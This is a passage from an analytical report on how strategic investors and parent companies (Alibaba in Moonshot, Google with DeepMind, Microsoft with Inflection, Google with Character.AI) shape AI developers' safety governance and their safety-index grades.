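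Microsoft and Nvidia, which both own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, helped write the list of risks that accompanies this index. There is no evidence that this affected any score, but strategic investors now have some influence over how outsiders measure the safety of companies they partly own.

### Alibaba's stake in Moonshot

The closest Chinese parallel to Amazon's stake in Anthropic is Alibaba's stake in Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Alibaba paid about $800 million for around 36% of the company, according to the 2024 annual report described in Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Becomes Major Shareholder in 'China's OpenAI' Moonshot*. Like Amazon, Alibaba rents out computing power and sells its own competing models, Qwen.

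Alibaba's stake in Moonshot is probably now below 36%. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* reports that Moonshot raised $500 million at a $4.3 billion valuation in December 2025, $2 billion at $20 billion in May 2026 and $3.5 billion at $35 billion in July. Those rounds would have reduced Alibaba's stake from 36% to about 26% if it had bought no new shares, but it took part in at least the December round. Even 26% is well above Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic.

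The institute didn't grade Moonshot, and a grade would be hard to interpret. The three Chinese companies it did grade scored between 0.47 and 0.88, so a low score for Moonshot would look typical of Chinese companies rather than a result of Alibaba's investment. Sacra notes that Moonshot has confidentially filed to list its shares in Hong Kong. The prospectus could show which decisions Alibaba can block, as Anthropic's did for Amazon and Google.

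### DeepMind asks Google for independence

When Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman was the most eager of the company's leaders to press Google for a board to oversee ethics and safety, according to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind.

DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by nonprofits. They argued that no single company should control the powerful AI they were trying to build, according to The Verge's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from its research.

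Google's parent, Alphabet, ended talks with DeepMind about its independence in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that DeepMind's work would instead go before an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. DeepMind's founders had little leverage because they had already sold the whole company and depended on Google for money.

DeepMind's safety work continued after the talks. Google DeepMind recently extended its published safety framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and risks from using models inside the company. Its overall grade is the third best of the nine. But the reviewers found that the company had in effect cancelled earlier commitments to pause, and that it was unclear whether anyone besides its executives could stop a release.

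Google's control has since become more direct. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, another founder, stepped down as chief executive to become chair, and his successor as head of the lab reports directly to Google's chief executive. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some engineers fear the barrier between DeepMind and Google is breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

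A rich parent company can also make it easier for a developer to delay a release. By August, Google DeepMind had missed three release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. Nolan doesn't link the delays to safety, but a stand-alone developer with large cloud bills might have been under more pressure to release something.

### Taking the staff and leaving the company

In November 2023 Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff. Four months later it hired most of the staff of Inflection, a developer it already partly owned, including Suleyman, who had co-founded the company after leaving Google. According to press reports, Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models.

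Inflection was a public benefit corporation and had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023. Those obligations stayed with Inflection, which still exists but turned to selling AI tools to businesses. Its directors had no authority over the team that had moved to Microsoft. Microsoft had signed the same White House commitments, so those still covered the team's work, but the team no longer worked under Inflection's legal duty to consider the public benefit.

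A licence-and-hire deal can therefore remove a developer's safeguards without anyone voting to change them. Anthropic's share structure protects it from a takeover but wouldn't stop a cloud provider from hiring away its researchers. Competition authorities can still review such deals. In September 2024, the CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it.

Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021 after the company declined, partly over safety concerns, to release a chatbot they had built. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired both founders with some of their staff.

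Character.AI kept running its service without them. Families sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had contributed to self-harm and deaths among young users. The companies agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026. Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025, more than a year after the deal. The lawsuits and public criticism explain that change better than Google's involvement does.

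The safety index's reviewers held the Character.AI lawsuits against Google DeepMind, even though Google had licensed Character.AI's technology without buying the company. A company that licenses a developer's technology can suffer from the developer's accidents, which gives it some reason to care about safety. The deal kept Shazeer at Google only until June 2026, when he left for OpenAI.

### Ownership changes along with everything else

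The selection effect that complicates studies of corporate venture capital also applies here, since Anthropic might have scored well with any shareholders. Those studies drew on thousands of start-ups, but nine developers are too few to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of country, size, age and the founders' beliefs.

Following one developer over time avoids some of these problems, but competition also changes over time. AI companies seemed fairly cautious about releasing new models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mallaby writes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers embraced ChatGPT, and Hassabis told him five months later, "This is wartime." Google owned DeepMind both before and after ChatGPT's release, so competition explains this shift better than ownership does.

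Google DeepMind is a poor example of how a developer would behave if strategic investments in OpenAI and Anthropic had never happened. Microsoft's money helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. If such investments push Google to release models sooner, Google becomes less cautious along with OpenAI and Anthropic, and comparing the three companies won't show the effect.

The retreat from promises to pause is the clearest pattern across different kinds of owner. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Google and Meta have no cloud provider as a minority investor, so developers can weaken or drop these promises without pressure from strategic investors. Such investors may still have added to the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI.

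Good safety practice, by industry standards, also exists under more than one kind of owner. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the other six companies in every domain. A company can therefore have minority strategic investors and still follow the best current practice, although the best overall grade is only a C+.

Among the differences in safety practice, ownership best explains whether anyone outside management has power over safety. Anthropic's trust can replace directors, and a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can stop a release. The reviewers couldn't identify a body at Google DeepMind that can halt a release independently of its executives. They found that Meta's safety framework gives the company's board no power over releases, and that xAI has no oversight body at all. Minority investment leaves a developer legally separate, which makes an outside check possible, but the founders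 still have to create one. Mistral is also legally separate, but it hasn't published a safety framework or a governance structure.
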